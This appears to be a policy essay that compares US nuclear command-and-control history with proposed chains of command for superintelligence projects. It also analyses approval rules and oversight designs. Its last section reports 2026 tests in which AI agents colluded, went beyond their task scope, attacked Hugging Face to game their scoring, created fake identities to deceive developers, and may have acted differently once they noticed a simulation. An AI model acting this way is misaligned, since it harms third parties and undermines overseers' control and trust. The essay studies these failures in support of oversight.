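Eisenhower worked on the wording himself because he worried that a commander might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He said that giving it to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". Even so, the final text mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without breaking his instructions. Eisenhower accepted this because he thought the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

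He also wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would find out and try to restrict American weapons or expel American forces. The arrangement stayed secret until the early 1980s. Burr does not dwell on one drawback of this secrecy, which is that the arrangement could not deter an enemy that did not know about it.

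In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might start "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this. Separate standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack, no matter which country had attacked. President Johnson changed these orders in October 1968, after every adviser at a meeting recommended it, so that commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

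Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions. The last formal one, which let the head of North American air defence use low-yield weapons under strict conditions, apparently ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a general who later ran Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". The permissions were also less necessary by then. Satellites could detect launches, communications had improved and submarines could survive a first strike, so officials no longer had to rely so heavily on a commander's judgement in the first minutes.

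### Locks, codes and paired keys

In the same years, engineers and officers were building safeguards into the weapons and the procedures around them. Each one answers a particular failure.

**Coded locks** are meant to prevent theft and unauthorised use. By 1960 the United States had spread nuclear weapons among its NATO allies, and members of Congress who looked into the arrangements were alarmed. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon, or that there might be "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The Joint Chiefs raised the always/never dilemma, objecting that no single device could make the weapons both safer and readier. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to Europe until there was a plan for locks. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, first called the locks "prescribed action links", but officials changed "prescribed" to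 "permissive", hoping to make them more acceptable to the military.

Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 6 June 1962) committed the government to buying permissive action links for all weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. The locks restored some of the protection that the civilian vaults had provided, since the people who held a weapon again lacked something they needed to use it. The navy took much longer, and until 1997 a missile submarine crew that had lost contact with its commanders could still technically launch.

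**The two-person rule** protects against a single person who is insane, disloyal or being blackmailed. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. For land-based missiles, according to Knight-Boyle, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50. The two officers in a crew turn their keys together, and the missiles launch if two of the five crews do so. This prevents one rogue crew from launching on its own and allows an ordered launch to go ahead even if three crews refuse.

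**Authentication** protects against forged orders. The President proves his identity with a code on a card known as the "biscuit". The command centre then sends the crews a short encrypted message with its own codes, which they check against sealed cards kept in a safe. The message also contains the codes that unlock the missiles, so a crew receives permission to fire and the ability to do so at the same time. If an attack destroyed the Pentagon's command centre, an aircraft could take over.

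**Screening** is meant to keep unreliable insiders away from nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s the Defense Department has run what it now calls the Personnel Reliability Program, which checks the health, finances, conduct and drug and alcohol use of people who work with the weapons. Supervisors continue to monitor them and can remove them from duty at short notice. The President does not go through any such screening.

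Feaver calls these layers hardware (the locks), software (the rules about who has the codes) and wetware (the people). He ranks the less sophisticated layers higher, so software beats hardware, and wetware beats both. Reviews of the system have found faults in the rules and the people more often than in the equipment. He also describes a "paradox of control". When senior commanders impose restrictions so tight that subordinates can't do their jobs, the subordinates invent workarounds, and the commanders have less control than they think.

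### Three failures

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board. American bombs have sensors that prevent an explosion unless the weapon goes through the physical sequence of a real attack, such as release from an aircraft and a long fall. As the bomber came apart, one of the bombs went through much of that sequence. Its parachute opened and most of the arming steps followed. In 1969 a Sandia engineer, Parker Jones, reviewed the accident and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Locks and loyal crews could not have helped, because nobody had given or disobeyed an order. Goldsboro showed that several safety devices can provide no more protection than one if the same accident defeats most of them.

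The second failure was on the "always" side. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, the President was separated from the military aide who carries his launch equipment. Hospital staff cut off his clothes and threw them away with the card that proved his identity still in a pocket. The FBI later found the card in a hospital bin, according to Knight-Boyle. The United States had spent enormous sums on satellites and airborne command posts so that a president could give an order at any moment, but Reagan was without his card for some hours. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months.

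The third happened in peacetime, without an accident or crisis. At Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in August 2007, airmen loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles that were supposed to have no nuclear warheads, but six of them did. The missiles sat on the aircraft overnight without the usual guard, and the crew then flew them to Louisiana. Several people had skipped checks that would have caught the mistake, each relying on the others. The President's authority over the warheads was never in doubt, but for about 36 hours nobody in his chain of command knew they had left their bunker. The following year, after it also emerged that missile parts had been sent to Taiwan by mistake, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the air force's civilian and military heads.

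These cases fit the findings of *A Sobering Duty*, Kos and Gibbons's study of presidents and nuclear weapons (reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2025). One of its seven themes is that mishaps undermined the command system.

### One person at the top

The safeguards protect the President's decision from everyone below him, but they don't limit what he can decide. He has sole authority to order a nuclear attack and needs nobody's agreement, whether or not an enemy has attacked first. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. The Secretary of Defense does not have to approve the order either, though many people believe he does.

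Truman wanted sole authority over nuclear weapons in order to prevent another nuclear attack, but its defenders now value it mainly for speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine perhaps half that. Because detecting the missile and sending out orders also take time, a president who wanted to respond before it landed would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Pentagon could then send the order within a minute, and land-based missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, could leave their silos two minutes later.

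In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for missile duty, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the course and eventually discharged him. His question still has no technical answer. Missile crews, then and now, can use codes to verify that an order is genuine, but they are in underground capsules with no idea why the president gave it.

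The usual reply is that more senior officers would know enough to object. Military law obliges them to refuse an illegal order, and Kehler says if a president had called him out of the blue, he would have wanted to know why they were having the conversation at all. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, is not very worried about a president who goes mad when there is no crisis, but he thinks there is much less protection against one who behaves erratically during a war, when an attack would be far easier to justify. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

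People close to the President have sometimes tried to improvise a check. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told officers to come to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the officers involved in nuclear command to call him if an order came from Donald Trump. Neither man had the authority to block an order, so officers who followed their instructions might have been disobeying the President. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman argue that such a safeguard is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional precedent. It also depends on the judgement of whoever steps in, who could quietly stop a justified order as well as a reckless one.

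Members of Congress have tried to change the law. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in September 2016 and reintroduced it in January 2025. It would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. A bill from Representative Scott Peters would require the Secretary of Defense to certify that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Other bills would declare that the United States will never use nuclear weapons first, or require the Secretary to notify Congress before carrying out an order when Congress has not declared war. None has become law. In a poll, 61% of Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, but few legislators have signed on to the bills. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes them as unlikely to move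 forward.

These proposals face serious objections. Courts might find that Congress can't restrict a commander-in-chief in the middle of a war, and officials could disagree about whether an attack had begun. A second person who must approve the order might be dead or unreachable. If that person is the Secretary of Defense, he may be a weak check because he owes his job to the President. The reform bills rightly concentrate on first strikes against a country that is not attacking, where most of these objections are much weaker because no incoming missile sets a deadline.

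Another approach is to give the President more time. Former Defense Secretary William Perry and the analyst Tom Collina would take land-based missiles off high alert and give up the option of launching them on warning of an attack. The United States received several false alarms during the Cold War, and this change would remove the danger that one starts a war. Weaver answers that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when technicians restart them. He also fears that in a crisis, Russia and the United States would race to put their missiles back on alert. Feaver favours giving the President more time through better communications and missile defences, but Russia and China have responded to American missile defence by developing new weapons to get past it.

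Knight-Boyle doubts that anyone has found a better system than sole authority, and concludes that only abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the risk. Her doubt about alternatives is more persuasive for retaliation than for first use. The historical record is only slightly reassuring. Kos and Gibbons found that presidents were horrified by plans for total nuclear war and sought to avoid using the weapons. But only 14 people have held this power, and a single exception would be enough to start a nuclear war.

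### The rule that humans decide

Feaver told the Senate that for decades engineers could have built a system that launched nuclear weapons without human involvement, and that every generation of leaders thought this would be extremely foolish. People make mistakes, but they can also notice that something is wrong. The Furtherance orders came closest to an automatic response, but officers would still have had to carry them out.

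In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping put this habit into a joint statement, affirming that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had agreed on this. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment in government, writes that it echoes existing American policy. The statement was political, not a treaty, and gave neither side a way to inspect the other's command system.

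The commitment also leaves machines a large role. Dumbacher expects AI to be used in early warning, intelligence and nuclear planning, and thinks the main danger is that it will feed false information into the system. A president with less than ten minutes to decide has little chance to check the information computers give him, so he could keep the commitment and still approve a decision that software had in effect already made.

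Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted people to be "involved" whenever AI, which the administration now calls "SI", makes a military decision, and that neither wanted it to take major military action on its own. This agreement is broader than the 2024 commitment, since it also covers conventional weapons, but it is vaguer because a person can be "involved" in a decision without making it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

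VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the idea, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

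New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that AI in nuclear systems may be a more promising subject for agreement than either AI or nuclear weapons in general. That is plausible, since no leader gains much from handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. But verifying a promise about software inside another country's most secret command system would be much harder than counting its missile silos.

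## What would a chain of command for superintelligence need?

A chain of command for superintelligence would have to cover decisions about whether to build the next model, who may work with it, where its weights go and whom it obeys, as well as orders to use it. No country has set up such a chain. Aschenbrenner called for one in 2024 but did not design it, and two later works tried to do so. Harris and Harris gathered proposals from the people they interviewed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, worked out how a project under direct US government control could limit its own dangers, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Neither design has been put into practice, and Harris and Harris admit that nobody has experience with this kind of oversight.

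### Six decisions that need an owner

A powerful model can be dangerous before anyone outside the project has used it. Its developers could misuse it, a spy could steal it, or it could escape their control. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that some of this could happen even during training, so someone needs to be responsible for decisions from early in the project.

Each decision involves four jobs. Someone proposes the step and makes the case for it, and someone else has to approve it before it happens. Another person can veto it even after approval. Later, a reviewer checks whether the decision was sound and whether people kept to its terms. A government project could divide the jobs like this:

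| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Can veto | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Technical team, with a safety case | Leaders for strategy, security and AI control, then a safety board by supermajority | President | Risk monitoring team |
| Use a new model inside the project | The team that wants it, for a named purpose | Safety board, by supermajority | Officer for AI control | Internal audit |
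| Copy or move weights off the secured machines | Staff who need the copy | Two custodians from different departments | Leader for security | Internal audit, against a register of all copies |
| Give the model access to networks or weapons | The agency that would use it | Safety board on technical safety, then the President on weapons | Officer for AI control | Inspector general and Congress |
| Change what the model is trained to obey | Technical team, in writing | President and safety board together | Officer for AI control | Outside evaluators, with notice to Congress |
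| Halt | Anyone on the technical staff, or the President | Nobody, since a halt takes effect at once | Nobody at first; later the board can end it | Safety board |

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed the board, the safety cases and the right of junior staff to halt a run. Harris and Harris proposed the three leaders and the officer for AI control. The entries for copying weights and for obedience are extrapolations from the same principles.

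A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Nuclear regulators already ask for something similar. The designer of an American reactor has to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a complete safety case for an AI system much more advanced than today's.

The rule requiring two signatures to copy weights has to be limited to copies that leave the secured machines. Anyone who gets one of those copies has a second model outside the chain of command. Engineers copy weights constantly, because a model with many users runs on many machines, and requiring two signatures for every copy would stop the work.

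Changing what the model obeys may be the most dangerous of the six decisions. A project could keep every other safeguard and still lose command if someone retrained the model to put one official's instructions above everyone else's. A technical board can test whether the retraining worked as claimed. But whom a national system should obey is a political question, so elected officials must be accountable for the decision.

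Hastings-Woodhouse draws a similar line for weapons. She wants the board to judge only whether a model is technically safe and leave its strategic use to the President and the wider policy establishment. She concedes that the line is blurred, because fear of a rival could change the board's tolerance for risk without anyone noticing.

Frontier developers make most of these decisions today, and few of them keep the jobs separate. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), nine of twelve companies scored 10% or less for oversight by a risk committee of the board, and most chief executives keep wide discretion over whether to go ahead. OpenAI scored 90%, because a committee of its board can demand reports and the board can reverse decisions. These scores are for written policies, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI's board would use its power.

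Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to cover some of the same decisions. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, he proposed that companies assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. He also wants them to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. Under his proposal, authorities could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. They could also block training if a model's capabilities passed set limits and the safeguards had not kept up, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported. Companies would still propose and approve each step, and the state could inspect and stop their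 work but not hold the weights or direct their use.

Some critics think nobody should be able to approve such a system. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, responded to the essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). If that bill passed, there would be no training run to approve, and the chain of command would mainly have to enforce the ban.

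### Who signs and who can raise the alarm

Harris and Harris want several leaders with different duties to sign major decisions. Before a training run that could produce a weapon, one leader would speak for strategy, one for security and one for control of the AI. Each would be responsible for preventing a different failure: falling behind a rival, theft of the model, or loss of control over it. The process also has to be fast, because they expect a race with China. They leave open how many independent signatures a decision needs and which decisions count as major.

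A former senior intelligence executive suggested that the project have an ombudsman for AI control. This would be a full-time job for someone with deep technical knowledge, some authority over development and deployment across the whole project, and direct access to its leaders. The ombudsman would assess the risk whenever the project wanted to loosen the restrictions on a model, for example so that it could support a cyberattack.

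The direct line is there because the first signs that people are losing control of a model may be ambiguous, and a team under pressure will be tempted to apply a superficial fix and carry on. Many company insiders told Harris and Harris that they didn't expect their leaders to act on evidence that a model was deceiving people. This is a weakness in the proposal, because an officer who reports to the project's leaders can do little if those leaders ignore the warning.

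Overseers therefore need sources of information besides the project's leadership, and Harris and Harris want them to talk to technical researchers "directly and constantly". An AI project could compartmentalize its researchers, as Groves did with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, but overseers would have to move freely between compartments. Researchers would have a duty to report problems, and whistleblower rules would protect them if they disagreed with their managers' assessments.

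Letting overseers speak to everyone makes each of them a target for foreign spies. Harris and Harris accept that information about major decisions has to stay within a small group, but they also fear the power such a group would have, and they don't resolve this tension. A few overseers with complete access seem better than many with partial access, because partial access leads officials to rely on what a company's policy team tells them.

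Under their most unusual proposal, a test team would use the project's models to try to convince certain colleagues of something false but strategically important. Once the models became good enough at this, nobody would be allowed to query them alone.

This resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, except that a model, unlike a warhead, can talk to the people guarding it. A model that could win over one trained person might also win over two sitting side by side. The second person would be a better safeguard if he followed the conversation from elsewhere, took no part in it and could end it.

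Some decisions cannot wait for approval, so Harris and Harris would authorize cyber operators in advance to make certain narrowly defined decisions in real time. The rest would go to someone with more democratic accountability. They also want someone to test the chain of command by looking for signs of duress or foreign influence among its members and for tampering with their communications.

They think the project should be able to halt development after a serious security breach, if evidence suggests that controlling a superintelligence will be too difficult, or if oversight is at serious risk of failing. The last condition is demanding, because a project that followed it would stop work over a broken chain of command even if the model was behaving perfectly.

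Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should oversee all this. If it has to be one department, they think it will probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from the possibility that the project should not succeed on schedule. She announces four priorities but names only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to align systems smarter than people (make them behave as intended). It should remain able to give up the race if it can't build AGI safely. And it should plan from the beginning for what follows AGI, including how to use an American advantage without violence or ending other countries' sovereignty. She thinks using the advantage this way may be impossible, in which case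 diplomacy should come first.

She then proposes seven safety features:

1. Information escalation. Technical teams report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings travel through a channel like CRITIC, which carries critical intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one.
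2. Pause protocols. Staff at any level can trigger a halt, and the project has to prove that it is safe to continue.
3. Board oversight. Congress creates a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to forbid a step.
4. Audit and risk monitoring. One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules and whether the rules work. Another estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
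5. A geopolitics division. It tracks rivals' progress and prepares for an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, theft of the weights and a coup by insiders. It stays separate from the teams building AGI, since they could use exaggerated reports of a rival's progress to justify going faster.
6. A verification project. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement that limits AI, such as controls built into the chips.
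7. A plan for automated research. The board limits how much authority AI researchers can have and how much they can speed up the work. If research went 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

The pause rules are the most detailed part of the design. Technical teams must present a safety case before pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data; before post-training, which shapes its behaviour; before anyone uses the model inside the project; and before each expansion of the model's access. The project can continue only if a supermajority of the board approves. If the teams have no convincing safety case, the project stops, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

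Between checkpoints, a worried researcher can stop a training run by telling a single designated contact. The researcher might then have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the board has the final say. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the line can stop production. She acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the rule, but thinks the approval requirement would limit the damage.

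The designated contact should not interact with the model, so that it can't persuade him to ignore a warning. But the data centre would have no outside connection, so the President's order to halt would also have to go through him. A foreign agent who wanted to keep a dangerous run going would therefore have to corrupt only one person. Having several contacts on duty, each able to stop the run alone, would fix this.

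The proposed board resembles the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The President chooses and the Senate confirms up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas the AI board's refusal would be binding.

Qualifications for an AI board are harder to define. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would choose members for their understanding of catastrophic risks. People who have studied these risks tend to be more worried than other researchers, so a president who wanted to move fast could call the board biased and might try to appoint people who knew less.

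She accepts that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, since nobody yet knows how to write the safety cases it would need. She considers this the main point of the design, though people who want to beat China to superintelligence will see it as a serious flaw.

### Where the nuclear model fails

A President ordering a nuclear strike chooses among a few options, but could tell an AI system to do almost anything. A code can prove that the President sent an instruction, but not how the system will carry it out. If an official with full authority told a system to protect the power grid, the system might comply by breaking into the networks of every country that could attack the grid.

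Harris and Harris want some way to validate the prompts given to the most dangerous models, but don't specify how. Reviewers couldn't check each prompt by hand if staff and software were sending thousands an hour. A more practical approach would be to approve a limited mandate that specifies the purpose, the networks and tools the system can use, and when the permission ends. Anything outside the mandate would need a new decision. Reviewers could then read every prompt that came close to the limits and a sample of the rest.

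An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, may create other agents to help it, so even a limited mandate can spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each new agent generally receive only part of its parent's permissions, and that someone govern it for as long as it exists. Each additional agent adds actions and messages that a human reviewer has to follow. A president gives a nuclear order to people, who understand roughly what it means and can object. In an AI project, a person's instruction might pass through ten layers of software before a machine acts on it.

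A thief who steals a nuclear bomb also takes its permissive action link, the lock built into the weapon, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves behind most of the model's safeguards, which are in the software and building around it. He can then retrain the copy to remove any restraint it learned in training. A president's order to halt stops only the copies that his own government controls.

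Unlike a nuclear weapon, the system may also advise the people who command it. Officials would be foolish not to use superintelligence to analyse intelligence reports and predict how rivals will respond, because it would be better at this than their staff. But the more they rely on it, the less they can check its advice. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the risk monitoring team could use the project's own models for forecasting, if the board approves. A model might then help to estimate its own danger, which would be unwise unless people could get the same estimate in some other way.

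The AI problem is easier in one respect, because starting a training run is never as urgent as answering a missile attack. Even in a race with China, a project could usually take a day to gather signatures, and Amodei thinks companies could wait months before using a new model to develop its successors. An AI project can therefore require more approvers than nuclear retaliation can, except in a few cases such as defence against a fast cyberattack.

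### How many people should have to agree?

Suppose that five people are able to approve an order. At any given time, each has a 2% chance of being compromised, meaning that he would approve an order he should refuse, and a 10% chance of being unreachable. Suppose also that all these chances are independent. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for the officials who would do this job. They give the following results:

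| Approvals needed | A bad order goes through | A good order fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only approver | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Two of five | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| All five | 0.0000003% | 41% |

Under the three-of-five rule, a bad order can pass only if at least three approvers are compromised. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98². Adding the chances of four and five gives about 0.008%. A good order fails if at least three people are unreachable. If each person has a 10% chance of being unreachable, the same calculation gives 0.86%.

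Requiring three of five approvers is better than relying on one. It makes a bad order about 250 times less likely to go through and a good order about 12 times less likely to fail. Requiring all five stops almost all bad orders, but 41% of good orders fail because at least one person is missing, which illustrates the always/never dilemma. These figures slightly favor committees because they leave out the possibility that a compromised approver might refuse good orders as well as approve bad ones. With those refusals included, good orders fail 1.4% of the time under three of five and 47% under unanimity.

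A halt needs a different rule. If any one of five people can order it, it fails only when all five are unreachable, which happens once in 100,000 times. The drawback is a 9.6% chance that at least one of them is compromised and could stop the work for no good reason. A needless halt would usually delay the work by some hours, while the harm from a missed halt could be irreversible. These numbers support Hastings-Woodhouse's combination of an easy halt and a restart that needs a supermajority. Relying on one designated contact is riskier because that person would be unreachable one time in ten.

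The figures in the table assume that the approvers make mistakes independently, which would not hold if they all received the same false briefing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all five receive a misleading report convincing enough to make each of them approve a bad order. Under the three-of-five rule, the chance that a bad order goes through rises from 0.008% to just over 1%, about 130 times higher. Requiring all five signatures barely helps, because all five have read the same report. The committee is still safer than a single approver, who would now approve a bad order about 3% of the time, but it has lost most of its advantage.

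A false briefing could come from a chief executive who controls what the government hears, from a foreign intelligence service, or from a persuasive model that all five approvers consult. Adding a sixth approver would not protect against any of these. It would help more if the approvers learned about the project in different ways. One might talk to the researchers every week, another might rely on outside evaluators, and a third might get intelligence from an agency with no stake in the project. Their job security matters too, because five officials whom the President can dismiss at once are not fully independent, however well informed they are.

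### Ambiguous tests and a stolen model

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a decision that a chain of command would face. A project is in the middle of automated AI research, with ambiguous results on some safety tests and signs that the next generation of superintelligence might go wrong. Delaying the next training run by three months would give researchers more confidence, but then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks such decisions need a government chain of command, though he isn't confident that a government would handle them competently.

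If the leaders treat this as one question, they have to weigh their fear of the model against their fear of China. The division of jobs described earlier would separate these concerns. The board would decide whether the next run is safe enough, and under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules it is not, because ambiguous test results do not make a safety case. The leader for security would be responsible for dealing with the theft. The leader for strategy would have to say, with evidence, what would be lost by waiting three months.

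The intelligence report deserves as much scrutiny as the safety tests. It makes two claims, that someone took the weights and that China is making rapid progress with them, and the first could be true without the second. The register of copies might help confirm a theft. A thief also needs chips to run the model, and Harris and Harris think the United States might still get better results from the same model if it had more compute. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. The approvers should also ask whether the current model helped analyse the intelligence. If it did, they need a second analysis from people who didn't use it.

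A confirmed theft would be a weaker argument for speed than it seems, because spies who could steal this model could probably steal the next one, and a faster run might mainly benefit China. Harris and Harris want the United States to win the race, but even they say it should secure its research before making progress towards superintelligence. The leader for security would therefore have a good reason to side with the board. The leader for strategy might still object that China could already be close to superintelligence, which would make every week of delay dangerous.

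The leaders would also have other choices besides starting immediately or waiting three months. They could give the researchers two weeks to run specific tests while security staff looked for the leak. They could use the current model, with limited permissions, to strengthen the country's defences. Or they could talk to Beijing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if America pauses, it should tell China, provide evidence of the danger if possible and seek a treaty. But Harris and Harris reported in 2025 that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China seriously.

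The hardest case would be a president who believed the report and wanted to start the run after the board had refused. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress make the board's approval a legal requirement. A president could argue that no law can bind him like this during a military emergency, and the run might be over before a court ruled. Congress could anticipate this by writing a narrow exception into the law, allowing the President to overrule the board for one training run, but only in writing and with immediate notice to the leaders of both parties in Congress. This would weaken the board's veto, but a president who used the exception would be on record as having accepted the risk.

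## Would AI systems carry out the orders they are given?

In a nuclear launch, officers turn keys and the missile either works or doesn't. An AI system, unlike a missile, would have to work out what the President meant, so a chain of command for superintelligence has one more link than a nuclear one. Even if everyone above that link did their job properly, the AI system could still fail to do what they ordered.

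An order can leave the choice of method to the AI system, as it did in a recent test. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from a simulated company network that it had built to be hard to attack. It gave each model the objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems, but no plan for doing so. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and devised new techniques along the way. They did what AISI asked, so the test measured their skill and provides little evidence about their obedience. Unlike a nuclear order, which names the weapon and the target, AISI's order specified only the result, and a government would want superintelligence for this kind of work.

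An AI system might exceed its orders, obey someone who has no right to give orders, or act faster than anyone can supervise. AI agents did all three in 2026, mostly during security tests in which the testers had switched off some safeguards.

### Going beyond the order

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each was told to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw, and that any other method would count as failure. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

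Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

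In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. At least one refused, calling the activity malicious. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in July that the agents may not even have considered their work cheating. Clearer orders would probably not have prevented the attack, since the agents understood the ones they had.

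About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, though they thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. The attack is therefore weak evidence about how a commercial product would behave, but better evidence about how a military system would, because a government that wanted AI to carry out cyberattacks would have to switch off the same filters.

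AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, in a simulation and again without the filters. The model completed an attack on software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope.

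OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be right, because a model can stay within its limits in one setting and exceed them in another. AISI also warned that Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. That could have made it more careful, if it expected testers to be watching, or less careful, if it concluded that nobody could get hurt.

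Small failure rates matter more when a government runs many copies. If runs were independent, a model that exceeded its orders in 6.3% of them would have about a 48% chance (1 − 0.937¹⁰) of doing so at least once in ten runs. At a rate of 29.2%, the chance would be 97%. Even a model with a failure rate of one in a thousand would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand runs.

Copies of one model are not independent, though. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons works because two people seldom go wrong in the same way at the same moment. Two copies of a model might often do so, which makes one copy a poor check on the other.

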